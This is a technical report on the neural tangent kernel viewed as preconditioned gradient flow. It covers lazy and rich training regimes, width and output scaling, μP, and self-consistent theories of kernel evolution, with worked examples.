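# The neural tangent kernel as preconditioned gradient flow: how weight-dependent preconditioners change the kernel during training

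## From gradient flow on weights to preconditioned flow on functions

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a function of two inputs that measures how a small training step on one input changes a neural network's output on the other. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, until those outputs come close to known answers. Following the weights directly often reveals little, since there may be billions of them and very different weights can produce the same function. With the kernel, we can follow the outputs instead. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that it stays constant during training when the network is infinitely wide. In a network of finite width, it generally changes because it depends on the weights.

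The kernel can also be described through a preconditioner, a positive semidefinite matrix that multiplies a gradient and so changes the speed and direction of movement. When a network's weights follow the plain gradient of the loss, the function that the network computes usually follows its own gradient multiplied by a matrix whose entries depend on the current weights. A change in the kernel during training is therefore a change in this preconditioner, which is often easier to write down than the kernel.

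### Gradient flow and the Jacobian

Take a network with p weights, collected in a vector θ, whose output on an input x is a single number f(x; θ). The training set has n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Stack the n outputs into a vector f and the labels into a vector y, and write r = f − y for the errors. The squared loss is

L = ½ ‖r‖² = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

The loss is a simple bowl-shaped function of the outputs, but it can have a complicated shape as a function of the weights because the outputs depend nonlinearly on them.

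The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the p partial derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights, and gradient flow is the limit in which the steps become infinitely small:

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

In the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats gradient flow as an idealization of small-step gradient descent rather than a separate algorithm. Unlike gradient flow, practical training takes finite steps, estimates the gradient from random batches of data and often adds momentum.

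Many training algorithms also multiply the gradient by a matrix before using it. In continuous time they follow

dθ/dt = −P ∇L(θ),

where P is the optimizer preconditioner. Plain gradient descent has P equal to the identity. Separate learning rates for separate layers give a diagonal P, and so does the popular optimizer Adam (momentum aside), which rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent size. Zhao also gives a geometric reading. For a positive definite P and a gradient g, the step proportional to −Pg is the displacement Δ that minimizes gᵀΔ plus a penalty proportional to Δᵀ P⁻¹ Δ. A large entry in a diagonal P thus makes movement along that weight cheap.

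The Jacobian J is the n × p matrix whose (i, j) entry is the derivative of f(xᵢ; θ) with respect to the weight θⱼ. If the weights change by a small vector Δ, the training outputs change by approximately JΔ.

### How the outputs move

The chain rule now gives the motion of the outputs in three steps.

1. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs, and its derivative with respect to the outputs is r. So ∇L(θ) = Jᵀ r.
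2. The weights therefore move according to dθ/dt = −P Jᵀ r.
3. The outputs move according to df/dt = J dθ/dt = −J P Jᵀ r.

Write K = J P Jᵀ. Since the labels do not move, the errors obey

dr/dt = −K r.

For a loss other than squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs replaces r in the equation for df/dt, and K keeps the same form.

The entry of K in row i and column j is ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ P ∇f(xⱼ), where each gradient is with respect to the weights. It is large when the two examples pull on the same weights in the same way. Nothing in the formula requires the inputs to belong to the training set, so it defines a function of any two inputs,

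Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ P ∇f(x′),

and this function is the neural tangent kernel. The output on a new input x moves according to df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) rᵢ. Each training error changes the new output in proportion to the kernel between the two inputs.

Papers differ on whether the definition of the NTK includes P. Jacot and colleagues worked with plain gradient descent, so the question did not arise. Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, call J P Jᵀ the "optimizer-modulated" NTK. This report calls it the effective kernel, and it reduces to the ordinary NTK when P is the identity. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) cites a survey by Kopaničáková and Riccietti in which gradient descent, Adam and natural gradient methods all have a kernel of this form and differ only in P.

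*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel in three lines, but then lists three reasons it looks hopeless to work with: it contains a sum over every weight in the network, it changes as the weights change, and it is random because the initial weights are random.

### Separating P, M and K

Most exactly solvable models are linear in their inputs. Their output is f(x) = βᵀx, where the predictor β is a vector of d coefficients that may depend on the weights in a complicated way. In a linear network with many layers, for example, β is the product of all the weight matrices. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) describes such models as alternative parametrizations of ordinary linear models and shows that the choice of parametrization is crucial to which predictor training finds.

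Let G be the d × p matrix of derivatives of β with respect to the weights, and let X be the n × d matrix whose rows are the training inputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to β is Xᵀr. The chain rule turns it into a gradient with respect to the weights, Gᵀ Xᵀ r, and the predictor then moves as

dβ/dt = −G P Gᵀ Xᵀ r = −M Xᵀ r, with M = G P Gᵀ.

M is the induced preconditioner. For gradient flow directly on the coefficients of a linear regression, M is the identity. A network that computes the same linear function has a different M, which depends on its architecture, current weights and optimizer. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) describes the equation as preconditioned gradient flow on the loss in function space, with a time-dependent matrix.

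The link to the kernel takes one more line. The training outputs are f = Xβ, so J = XG, and

K = J P Jᵀ = X G P Gᵀ Xᵀ = X M Xᵀ.

The matrices P, M and K are easy to confuse because each multiplies something like a gradient. They differ in size and in what they update.

| Matrix | Size | What it multiplies | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | p × p | gradient of the loss with respect to the weights | the weights θ |
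| M = G P Gᵀ | d × d | gradient of the loss with respect to the predictor | the predictor β |
| K = J P Jᵀ | n × n | errors at the training points | the training outputs f |

Papers use these letters differently. Li and Huang write the optimizer's matrix, P in the table, as M⁻¹. Kunin and colleagues at one point use P for the errors.

The formula K = X M Xᵀ separates the kernel into the data X and the preconditioner M. The data do not change during training, so any change in K must come from a change in M. A change in M is guaranteed to change K only when X has full column rank. With fewer training points than coefficients, M can change in ways that leave K the same on the training set but change the kernel xᵀ M x′ between new inputs. In that case, a constant K on the training data does not prove that M is constant.

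A network that is not linear in its inputs has no short vector β to track, but K = J P Jᵀ still holds, and K is the preconditioner on the outputs. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) states the same fact geometrically for plain gradient flow: the output follows the gradient flow of the loss in a time-varying metric induced by the map from weights to functions.

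In principle, the choice of P gives considerable control over K. *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that a suitable preconditioner on the weights can replace the NTK with any chosen kernel. This requires a pseudo-inverse of the matrix of weight gradients, and the computation needed is proportional to the number of weights times the square of the number of data points.

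### Why the loss cannot rise

A symmetric matrix A is positive semidefinite if vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every vector v. If P has this property, then so does K, because vᵀ J P Jᵀ v is the same as uᵀ P u with u = Jᵀv. The loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = rᵀ dr/dt = −rᵀ K r ≤ 0.

A positive semidefinite preconditioner can change the path and speed of gradient flow, but it can never make the cost increase. Jacot and colleagues express the same result by saying that the cost falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of its gradient under the kernel.

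The argument uses only the value of K at one instant, so it holds whether or not the kernel is changing. Zhao extends it to bound the rate of convergence. If every eigenvalue of K stays above some positive number λ throughout training, then rᵀKr ≥ λ‖r‖² = 2λL, and the loss at time t is at most e^(−2λt) times its initial value. This bound holds even if the kernel changes a lot during training, so fast convergence to zero training loss is not evidence that a network has a fixed kernel.

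The guarantee that the loss cannot rise does not cover finite steps, which can overshoot the minimum, or momentum and noisy gradient estimates, which can temporarily raise the loss. Li and Huang show that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, adds a drift to the motion of the function. Under gradient flow, the loss including this penalty still cannot rise, but the fit to the data can get worse. The loss can also stay constant while errors remain. If K has a zero eigenvalue, some pattern of errors produces no movement.

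### The fixed-kernel solution

K is a symmetric n × n matrix, so it has n perpendicular eigenvectors qᵢ, with K qᵢ = λᵢ qᵢ. Each qᵢ is a pattern of errors across the training set, for example "all outputs too high by the same amount". Any vector of errors is a weighted sum of these patterns, r = Σᵢ cᵢ qᵢ, and multiplying it by K multiplies each coefficient cᵢ by the eigenvalue λᵢ.

If K is constant, the equation dr/dt = −K r separates into n independent equations, dcᵢ/dt = −λᵢ cᵢ, and their solutions are

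cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢ t).

Each error mode decays exponentially at its own rate, independently of the others, except that a mode with λᵢ = 0 never decays. With finite steps of size η, k steps multiply the error in mode i by (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ, which grows without bound in magnitude if ηλᵢ exceeds 2. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size, and the smallest determines how long the last errors take to vanish. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) relates overall convergence to the ratio of these two eigenvalues, the condition number, and notes that in practice only a few eigenvalues are large, so most modes converge slowly.

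A fixed kernel also settles the predictions on new inputs. Let k(x) be the vector of kernel values Θ(x, xᵢ) between a new input and the training inputs. If K is invertible, integrating the errors over time gives

f(x, t) = f(x, 0) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) r(0).

If the network's outputs all start at zero, its prediction at x approaches k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y as training continues. This is the formula for kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from similarities between inputs and has no layers or hidden features to train. Under these conditions, the initial kernel, the initial outputs and the labels determine the whole course of training.

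The gaps between eigenvalues can be large. For 512 images of handwritten digits and a network 10,000 neurons wide, Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The error along the leading mode therefore halves in about 15 of their time units, and the error along the second mode in about 640. The leading mode is nearly a constant function, so such a network would correct its average output long before it began to distinguish digits. Jacot and colleagues took this ordering as a reason for early stopping, since modes with small eigenvalues are typically noisier.

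The preference for modes with large eigenvalues is called spectral bias, but the term also has a narrower meaning. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, defines it as the tendency of deep networks to learn the low-frequency components of a target much faster than the high-frequency ones, and cites experiments by Rahaman and colleagues in which networks matched the Fourier coefficients of their target from low to high order. The two meanings coincide in special settings, such as when the data are uniform over a sphere and the kernel is stationary, because the kernel's eigenfunctions are then the Fourier functions. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) derives a broader rule for very deep networks in the linearized regime, where the kernel's eigenvectors line up with the principal modes of the dataset. The eigenvalue definition is more useful here because it applies to any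 K and shows that a different P can produce a different bias.

### A worked example

Ordinary linear regression is the simplest case. The weights are the coefficients themselves, so β = θ, G is the identity and M = P. Suppose there are two training inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), both with label 1, training starts from β = (0,0), and the optimizer preconditioner is P = diag(4,1). Then X is the identity, so K = X M Xᵀ = diag(4,1). The error on (1,0) decays as e^(−4t) and the error on (0,1) decays as e^(−t). At t = 1, about 2% of the first error and about 37% of the second remain. Plain gradient descent would have left about 37% of both.

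In this example P, M and K are all the same matrix, which hides the differences between them. Change the inputs to (1,1) and (1,−1) and keep everything else. P and M are still diag(4,1), but the kernel becomes

K = X M Xᵀ = [5 3; 3 5],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its eigenvalues are 8 and 2, and its eigenvectors are proportional to (1,1) and (1,−1). Neither training point now has a rate of its own. The average of the two errors decays as e^(−8t), and the difference between them decays as e^(−2t). The optimizer and the model are exactly as before, and only the data have changed.

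When the data do not determine a unique solution, the preconditioner affects which solution training reaches, as well as how fast. Suppose the only training example is (1,1) with label 1. Every β whose coefficients add to 1 fits it. Starting from zero, plain gradient flow moves along (1,1) and ends at (0.5, 0.5), while the flow with P = diag(4,1) moves along (4,1) and ends at (0.8, 0.2). Both solutions have zero training loss, but their predictions differ on almost every new input.

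### Lazy and rich training

In linear regression the outputs are linear in the weights, so the Jacobian J is constant. In a neural network J generally depends on the weights, so the kernel K = J P Jᵀ changes as the weights change. If the optimizer updates the preconditioner P during training, that can also change K.

A model with a single weight shows how treating the kernel as constant can fail. Let β = θ², so that G = 2θ and, for plain gradient flow, M = 4θ² = 4β. The model is trained on one input, x = 1, with label 1, starting at β = 0.01. The initial kernel is 0.04, and if it stayed constant, the error would take about 17 units of time to halve. But M grows with β, so the true equation is dβ/dt = 4β(1 − β), and the error halves at about 1.15. By the end of training, the kernel has grown a hundredfold. The fixed-kernel prediction is too slow by a factor of 15. It also has the wrong shape,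 because β follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then faster.

Training is *lazy* when the kernel barely changes, so that the network behaves like a fixed kernel method. Chizat and colleagues, who coined the term, define training as lazy if the network stays close to its linearization, the linear approximation around its initial weights, until the algorithm stops. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that a network's training approaches that of its linearized model as the width grows, so very wide networks can be lazy. Any network must move its weights to learn, and Chizat and colleagues propose a relative condition for laziness, which is that the loss falls substantially while the Jacobian hardly changes.

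Training is *rich*, or feature-learning, when the kernel changes substantially and adapts to the task. The lecture text *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the effective kernel as evolving toward the target function, which can greatly reduce the number of examples the network needs if the initial kernel suits the task badly. Many researchers are therefore unsatisfied with a theory of frozen kernels. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that learning with a frozen kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how it learns.

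Lazy and rich are the ends of a scale, and placing a network on it requires a measure. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, and later Kunin and colleagues used the kernel distance between two times s and t,

S(s, t) = 1 − ⟨K(s), K(t)⟩ / (‖K(s)‖ ‖K(t)‖).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as vectors. For positive semidefinite matrices, both the fraction and S lie between 0 and 1. For example, the distance between diag(4,1) and the identity is about 0.14. Kunin and colleagues associate lazy training with S(0, t) near 0 and rich training with values well above 0.

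Kernel distance ignores changes of scale. The distance between diag(4,1) and diag(8,2) is zero, although training is twice as fast with the second. This choice is defensible because multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by it, as Jacot and colleagues point out. But a small distance does not guarantee a correct prediction. In the one-weight model the kernel is a single positive number, so S is exactly zero throughout training, even though the fixed-kernel forecast is off by a factor of 15.

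The distance is also insensitive to changes in small eigenvalues. The distance between diag(100,1) and diag(100,5) is less than 0.001, even though the slow mode has become five times faster, and slow modes determine how long training takes. A large S is good evidence that the fixed-kernel solution has failed, but a small S is only partial evidence that it holds.

For models linear in their inputs, the kernel K changes during training only through M = G P Gᵀ, because the data matrix X is fixed. Under plain gradient flow P is also fixed, so M changes only through G, the derivative of the predictor with respect to the weights. The question for each architecture is when M depends on the weights strongly enough that K cannot be treated as constant while the loss is falling.

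## Wide networks: when the kernel stays fixed and when it moves

With a constant optimizer preconditioner P, the kernel changes only if the gradients of the outputs change as the weights move. How fast they change depends on the network's second derivatives. In some wide networks, the outputs can reach their labels before those second derivatives have any noticeable effect.

### The kernel's rate of change

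Write gᵢ for the gradient of the output f(xᵢ) with respect to the weights, so that Kᵢⱼ = gᵢᵀ P gⱼ. Let Hᵢ be the p × p matrix of second derivatives of the same output. As the weights move, the gradient changes at the rate dgᵢ/dt = Hᵢ dθ/dt, and gradient flow sets dθ/dt = −P Σₖ rₖ gₖ. The product rule then gives

dKᵢⱼ/dt = −Σₖ rₖ (gᵢᵀ P Hⱼ P gₖ + gⱼᵀ P Hᵢ P gₖ).

If the outputs are linear in the weights, every Hᵢ is zero and the kernel stays constant. Otherwise the kernel changes for as long as errors remain. The same errors also drive the change in the outputs, so small errors slow both equally. The relevant measure is therefore how much the kernel changes per unit change in the outputs.

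Consider a network with one hidden layer of h neurons,

f(x) = (1/√h) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼᵀx),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, and all the weights start with sizes around 1. The movement of the kernel follows from counting powers of h, with P equal to the identity.

1. Each derivative of f has size about 1/√h. The squares of about h such derivatives add up to about 1, so the kernel is of order 1.
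2. To move the output by 1, each weight needs to move by only about 1/√h, because h contributions of size 1/√h × 1/√h add up to 1.
3. Second derivatives also have size about 1/√h, and they are zero between weights of different neurons. The weight movements in step 2 therefore change each derivative by about 1/h, which is a fraction 1/√h of its size.

With 10,000 neurons, the output can change by 1 while each weight and each derivative changes by about 1%. The output sums the contributions of all the neurons, but each derivative depends only on the few weights of its own neuron.

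### The infinite-width theorem

Jacot and colleagues proved a version of this for networks of any depth. In their parameterization, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and divides by the square root of the input's width, and the initial weights are independent standard normal numbers. Conventional networks omit the division and start with smaller weights. Both kinds of network can represent the same functions, but the division also shrinks the derivatives, so they train differently at the same learning rate.

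The first of their two theorems concerns the start of training. As the hidden layers widen, the random initial kernel converges to a deterministic one that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. For one hidden layer the reason is simple, as *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* shows: the kernel is an average of h independent terms, one per neuron, so the law of large numbers applies. For deeper networks the limit follows a recursion,

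Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = Θ⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) Σ̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) + Σ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′).

Here Σ is the average product of a neuron's activations on the two inputs (plus a constant for the biases), and Σ̇ is the average product of the activation function's slopes. The last term comes from training the final layer, and the first comes from training all the layers below it. The lower layers therefore contribute to learning in the limit, even though each neuron's activation hardly changes.

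By the second theorem, the kernel stays at this limit throughout training, up to any fixed time. The theorem requires a smooth activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU, max(0, z). Jacot and colleagues expected the result to hold without this condition, and they used ReLU in their experiments. The proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not determine how wide a real network must be for its kernel to stay close to the limit.

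Jacot and colleagues trained networks of depth 4 to learn the product of two coordinates, and compared the kernel before and after 200 steps. At width 500 it visibly grew, while at width 10,000 it stayed almost fixed. In another test, on handwritten digits, they chose a target that differed from the initial outputs along a single eigenvector of the kernel. With a fixed kernel, the outputs should move to such a target in a straight line. They compared widths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider networks strayed less from this line. The narrower networks also converged faster, which they tentatively attributed to the growth of the kernel.

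### Scale rather than width

Chizat and colleagues turned their relative condition for laziness into a criterion that applies to differentiable models of any kind and does not involve width. Take one small gradient step of size η. The loss falls by about the fraction η‖∇L‖²/L. The Jacobian changes by at most the fraction η‖∇L‖ ‖D²f‖/‖J‖, where D²f stands for the second derivatives of all the outputs. Training is lazy if the first fraction is much larger than the second. For squared loss, and up to a constant factor, this holds when

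κ = ‖f − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖J‖² ≪ 1,

with every quantity taken at the start of training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network with a large κ may still turn out to be lazy.

Multiplying the model's output by a constant α multiplies its first and second derivatives by α, so the ratio ‖D²f‖/‖J‖² falls as 1/α. As long as the initial error stays bounded, κ falls at the same rate. Chizat and colleagues rescaled the loss by 1/α² so that the speed of training does not depend on α. They proved that if the initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearized model's. Almost any smooth model, even a very small one, becomes lazy in this way.

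Width matters because of the output factor that usually comes with it. For a random one-hidden-layer network with h neurons and output factor c(h), Chizat and colleagues bounded the expected κ by a multiple of

1/√h + 1/(h c(h)).

If c(h) = 1/√h, as in the count above, both terms vanish as h grows. If c(h) = 1/h, the second term equals 1 at every width, so the bound no longer implies laziness.

Large initial weights can have the same effect as a large α. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional data generated by a three-neuron network. Test error rose with the variance of the initial weights, then leveled off at the error of the linearized model. In that problem, networks with a nearly fixed kernel could fit the training data but made worse predictions.

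### An example with two weights

The effect of scale can be worked out exactly in the model f = α(ab − 1), with a single training example whose label is 1. Both weights start at 1, so the output starts at 0. The derivatives are αb and αa, which makes the kernel

K = α²(a² + b²),

or 2α² at the start. Because a and b start equal and follow the same equation, they remain equal. Training ends when α(a² − 1) = 1, so a² = 1 + 1/α, and the final kernel is 2α²(1 + 1/α). The kernel has grown by exactly the fraction 1/α.

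Chizat and colleagues' κ is 1/(2α) here, since ab has a second-derivative matrix of norm 1 and a gradient of squared norm 2. The table compares three values of α. Its last column gives the error in the fixed-kernel prediction of how long the training error takes to halve.

| α | κ at the start | Final a and b | Growth of the kernel | Fixed-kernel forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 10.05 | 10,000% | 15 times too long |
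| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 100% | 26% too long |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 1% | 0.3% too long |

All three models have the same two weights and can represent the same functions. With α = 100, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the label, so training ends before the derivatives change much. Starting the weights at unequal sizes would also alter the kernel's path, because it changes the balance between the layers.

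### The boundary in scale and width

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2020) mapped the boundary between lazy and rich training by varying α over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths. Most of the networks had three hidden layers and learned to sort 10,000 images of clothing into two groups. The output factor included the usual 1/√h. The experiments also subtracted the initial output, as in the two-weight example, so that a large α would not produce very large errors at the start.

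The results depended on α and the width h almost entirely through the product √h α. Plotted against this product, with a suitable rescaling, the test error curves for different widths coincided. The boundary between a fixed and a moving kernel therefore lies at an α proportional to 1/√h. Once √h α reached about 1,000, test error matched that of a network with its kernel frozen at initialization. At width 100, this requires α = 100. With α = 1, the case in Jacot and colleagues' theorem, it would require a width of one million if the same threshold holds there.

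Geiger and colleagues explain the boundary by comparing two times. With the loss divided by α², lazy training takes a time of order 1 at any width and any α. The last-layer weights and the inputs to the hidden neurons move at a speed of about 1/(√h α), so they need a time of about √h α to change substantially. Training ends long before then if √h α is large, but if it is small, the kernel changes substantially while most of the error remains.

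They also measured the change in the kernel directly, relative to its initial size. On the lazy side, it was proportional to 1/(√h α). On the rich side, it grew as (√h α)⁻ᵃ with a ≈ 1.3, about twentyfold for every tenfold decrease in √h α. A heuristic argument that assumes all layers grow by the same factor until the output is large enough gives a = 2/(1 + 1/L) for L hidden layers. For three hidden layers, a is 1.5, a little above the measured value. For L = 1, a is 1, which matches the 1/α growth in the two-weight example.

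A moving kernel did not always give better predictions. Fully connected networks usually had lower test error in the lazy regime, including on images of digits, letters and clothing. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, did better in the rich regime on CIFAR-10 photographs. Chizat and colleagues' finding that lazy training hurts generalization therefore does not hold for every architecture and dataset.

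If an experiment increases the width h while keeping α fixed, √h α also grows, and the network moves from rich to lazy training. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, warns that such experiments mix the effect of width with the effect of richness. This shift also explains why Geiger's group earlier found that, at fixed α, the average prediction of several networks was most accurate at some finite width.

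### Mean-field scaling

To keep the kernel moving as the width h grows, α must shrink in proportion to 1/√h. For one hidden layer, this changes the output factor from 1/√h to 1/h, which is called *mean-field scaling*.

1. Each derivative of the output has size about 1/h, and the squares of h of them add up to only 1/h.
2. To move the outputs at an ordinary speed, the learning rate must be about h. In preconditioner terms P = hI, which brings the effective kernel J P Jᵀ back to order 1.
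3. Each weight now moves at a speed of about h × 1/h = 1, so the weights and derivatives change by amounts comparable to their initial sizes.

| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output factor | 1/√h | 1/h |
| Learning rate | 1 | h |
| Output at the start | about 1 | about 1/√h |
| Movement of each weight | about 1/√h | about 1 |
| Relative change in the kernel | tends to 0 | stays of order 1 |

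The output is now an average over neurons. As h grows, it approaches an integral over a probability distribution of neuron weights, and training moves that distribution according to a partial differential equation. This limit is deterministic, like the NTK limit, but its kernel changes with the distribution.

### Maximal-update scaling for deep networks

In deeper networks every layer needs its own scaling. Yang and Hu derived one in 2021, the *maximal update parameterization* or μP, and proved that it allows feature learning at infinite width. Karkada gives a simpler derivation for a linear network with three layers,

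zₗ = gₗ Wₗ zₗ₋₁,

where gₗ is a constant multiplier and the entries of Wₗ start with standard deviation σₗ. The derivation imposes three requirements on a gradient step. The outputs should change by an amount that does not depend on width. The change in each layer's activations should contribute to reducing the loss. And each layer's own weight update should account for a substantial part of the change in its activations, so that no layer is effectively frozen.

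These requirements, together with hidden activations of ordinary size, leave only one free choice, which is how much a hidden layer's activations change. This change scales as ‖Δz‖ ~ hᵖ, where the exponent p (not the number of weights here) lies between 0 and ½. The hidden layers then have multipliers of ‖Δz‖ divided by the square root of their input width, the output layer has a multiplier of 1/√h, and all initial weights have standard deviation 1/‖Δz‖. Setting p = 0 gives the parameterization of Jacot and colleagues, and p = ½ gives μP.

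A vector of h activations with sizes around 1 has length √h. At p = ½, its change is as long as the vector. For any smaller p, the relative change vanishes as the network widens. Karkada also estimates the second-order effect of a step on the output, which the linearized model omits. This effect is of order ‖Δz‖²/h = h²ᵖ⁻¹, while the first-order effect is of order 1. Ignoring constants, at width 10,000 the second-order effect is 0.0001 for p = 0, 0.01 for p = ¼ and 1 for p = ½. A network of finite width thus passes smoothly from lazy to rich as p increases, but at infinite width every p below ½ is lazy.

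Outside this range, training fails in wide networks. If p is below 0, the initial outputs blow up. If p is above ½, the updated weights amplify the gradients until training becomes unstable. Karkada confirmed both failures in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

Mean-field scaling and μP distribute the factors of h differently, which can make them look like different methods. Multiplying a layer's gₗ by a constant c and dividing its initial weights by c leaves the function unchanged but multiplies that layer's part of J P Jᵀ by c². Multiplying the layer's learning rate by c² instead has the same effect on the kernel. A power of h can therefore move between the architecture and the optimizer preconditioner without changing how the outputs train.

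### Self-consistent equations for a moving kernel

The training dynamics have a simple closed-form solution when the kernel is fixed, but generally not when it moves. In a very wide network, a moving kernel still follows a deterministic path, and Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) derived equations for it in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*. They adapted *dynamical mean-field theory*, a method from statistical physics that replaces a large system of interacting parts, here neurons, with one typical part that responds to averages over all the others.

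In their theory, the parameter γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning and is the reciprocal of Geiger and colleagues' √h α. The theory describes each layer with two kinds of kernel. Φ measures how similar the layer's activations are for two inputs at two times, and G does the same for the gradients that flow back through the layer. The neural tangent kernel is a sum over layers of products of Φ and G, so Φ and G determine how the outputs change during training.

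At infinite width, the neurons in a layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. That distribution depends on Φ and G, which are averages over the same distribution, so Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for them by iteration.

1. Start with a guess for Φ and G at all times.
2. Simulate many independent neurons. Each receives a random Gaussian signal, whose correlations come from the current kernels, plus γ₀ times an accumulated response to the training errors so far.
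3. Average over the simulated neurons to obtain new values of Φ and G, and repeat until the values settle.

When γ₀ = 0, only the random Gaussian signal remains, and the kernel stays constant. If γ₀ is positive, the response to past errors changes the neurons, which changes the kernel.

For a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of equal size, no simulation is necessary. Let e be the length of the error vector and Y the length of the label vector. Then

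de/dt = −2e √(1 + γ₀²(Y − e)²).

The rate starts at 2 and rises to 2√(1 + γ₀²Y²) as the error falls to zero. With Y = 1, the final rate is 0.5% higher than the initial one for γ₀ = 0.1, 41% higher for γ₀ = 1, and ten times as high for γ₀ = 10. The hidden layer's similarity kernel Φ grows only along the direction of the labels, so the hidden features adapt to the task.

For small γ₀, the kernel in this example grows by about γ₀²Y²/2, which is second order in γ₀, whereas in the two-weight model it grew by 1/α, which is first order in 1/α. The orders differ because the first-order effects cancel when averaged over neurons with random signs. When the output must rise, neurons whose two weights have the same sign grow, while those whose weights have opposite signs shrink. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that this cancellation is general at infinite width. The relative change in the kernel is then of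 order γ₀²L, or L/(α²h), so deeper networks move further from their initial kernel. On the lazy side, Geiger and colleagues measured a change that scales with the first power of 1/(√h α), not the second, possibly because the cancellation is incomplete with a finite number of neurons.

Weight decay can also move the kernel, even at infinite width. For networks with ReLU or linear activations in NTK scaling, it eventually shrinks both the kernel and the outputs to zero. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that a larger γ₀ can prevent this collapse. After this rich training, the network's predictions match those of kernel regression with the final kernel produced by training and a regularization term proportional to the weight decay.

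The theory's computing time grows with the cube of the product of the number of training examples and the number of time steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan describe the derivation as not entirely rigorous, and it assumes that the number of examples and the training time stay fixed while the width grows.

### Unequal node scaling

The freezing argument requires every neuron to have a small share of the output. *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling* (Caron, Ayed and colleagues, 2023) drops this requirement. Its networks have one hidden layer of h neurons, and training changes only the layer's incoming weights. The output of neuron j is multiplied by √sⱼ, where the shares sⱼ add up to 1. A fraction c of the total is divided equally among all the neurons, and the rest follows a fixed decreasing sequence, for example proportional to 1/j². With c = 1, every share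 is 1/h, which is NTK scaling.

They applied the equation for dK/dt at the start of training and averaged over random initial weights. For smooth activation functions, the expected rate of change is proportional to

Σⱼ sⱼ².

This sum is 1/h when the shares are equal, so it vanishes as the network widens. With unequal shares it approaches a positive limit, (1 − c)² times the sum of squares of the decreasing sequence. For the 1/j² sequence the sum of squares is 0.4, so c = ½ gives a limit of 0.1. Equal shares would give 0.0005 at a width of 2,000, which is 200 times smaller. With unequal shares, a few neurons keep a finite share of the output at any width, and their weights must move by a finite amount.

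Caron and colleagues also proved that the training error still converges to zero exponentially if c is positive and the network is wide enough. They split the kernel into a part from the equal shares and a part from the unequal ones. The part from the equal shares stays almost constant and keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the whole kernel above a positive bound, while the other part can change during training.

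For ReLU networks, the width this proof requires grows with at least the sixth power of the number of training examples. The experiments used 2,000 neurons, far fewer than the proof requires, but the results still matched the theory. On 100 artificial examples, the network with equal shares trained fastest and its kernel barely changed, while the kernels and weights of the networks with unequal shares changed considerably.

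### How well the limits describe real widths

Finite width makes networks with different random initial weights differ from one another. In NTK scaling, it also lets the kernel change during training.

Geiger and colleagues found that the variance of the trained outputs fell as 1/h in both lazy and rich training. When they averaged the predictions of 20 networks, the test error became almost independent of width, so most of the benefit of extra width in their setting came from reducing this variance. The 2026 *Pre-Strings* lectures derive the finite-width corrections for untrained networks with one hidden layer. The outputs of these networks approach a Gaussian distribution as the width grows, and the leading departure from it, which involves four outputs at a time, is of order 1/h. These calculations apply at initialization, so they do not determine how far the kernel moves during training.

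The estimate L/(α²h) suggests that the kernel changes by around 1% for ten hidden layers of width 1,000 at α = 1, up to a constant that depends on the task and may be large. The estimate fails once feature learning is strong. Bordelon and Pehlevan tested several approximations on a linear network with five hidden layers of width 1,000 and γ₀ = 1. The full self-consistent theory reproduced the loss curve, but neither the fixed kernel nor its leading correction did.

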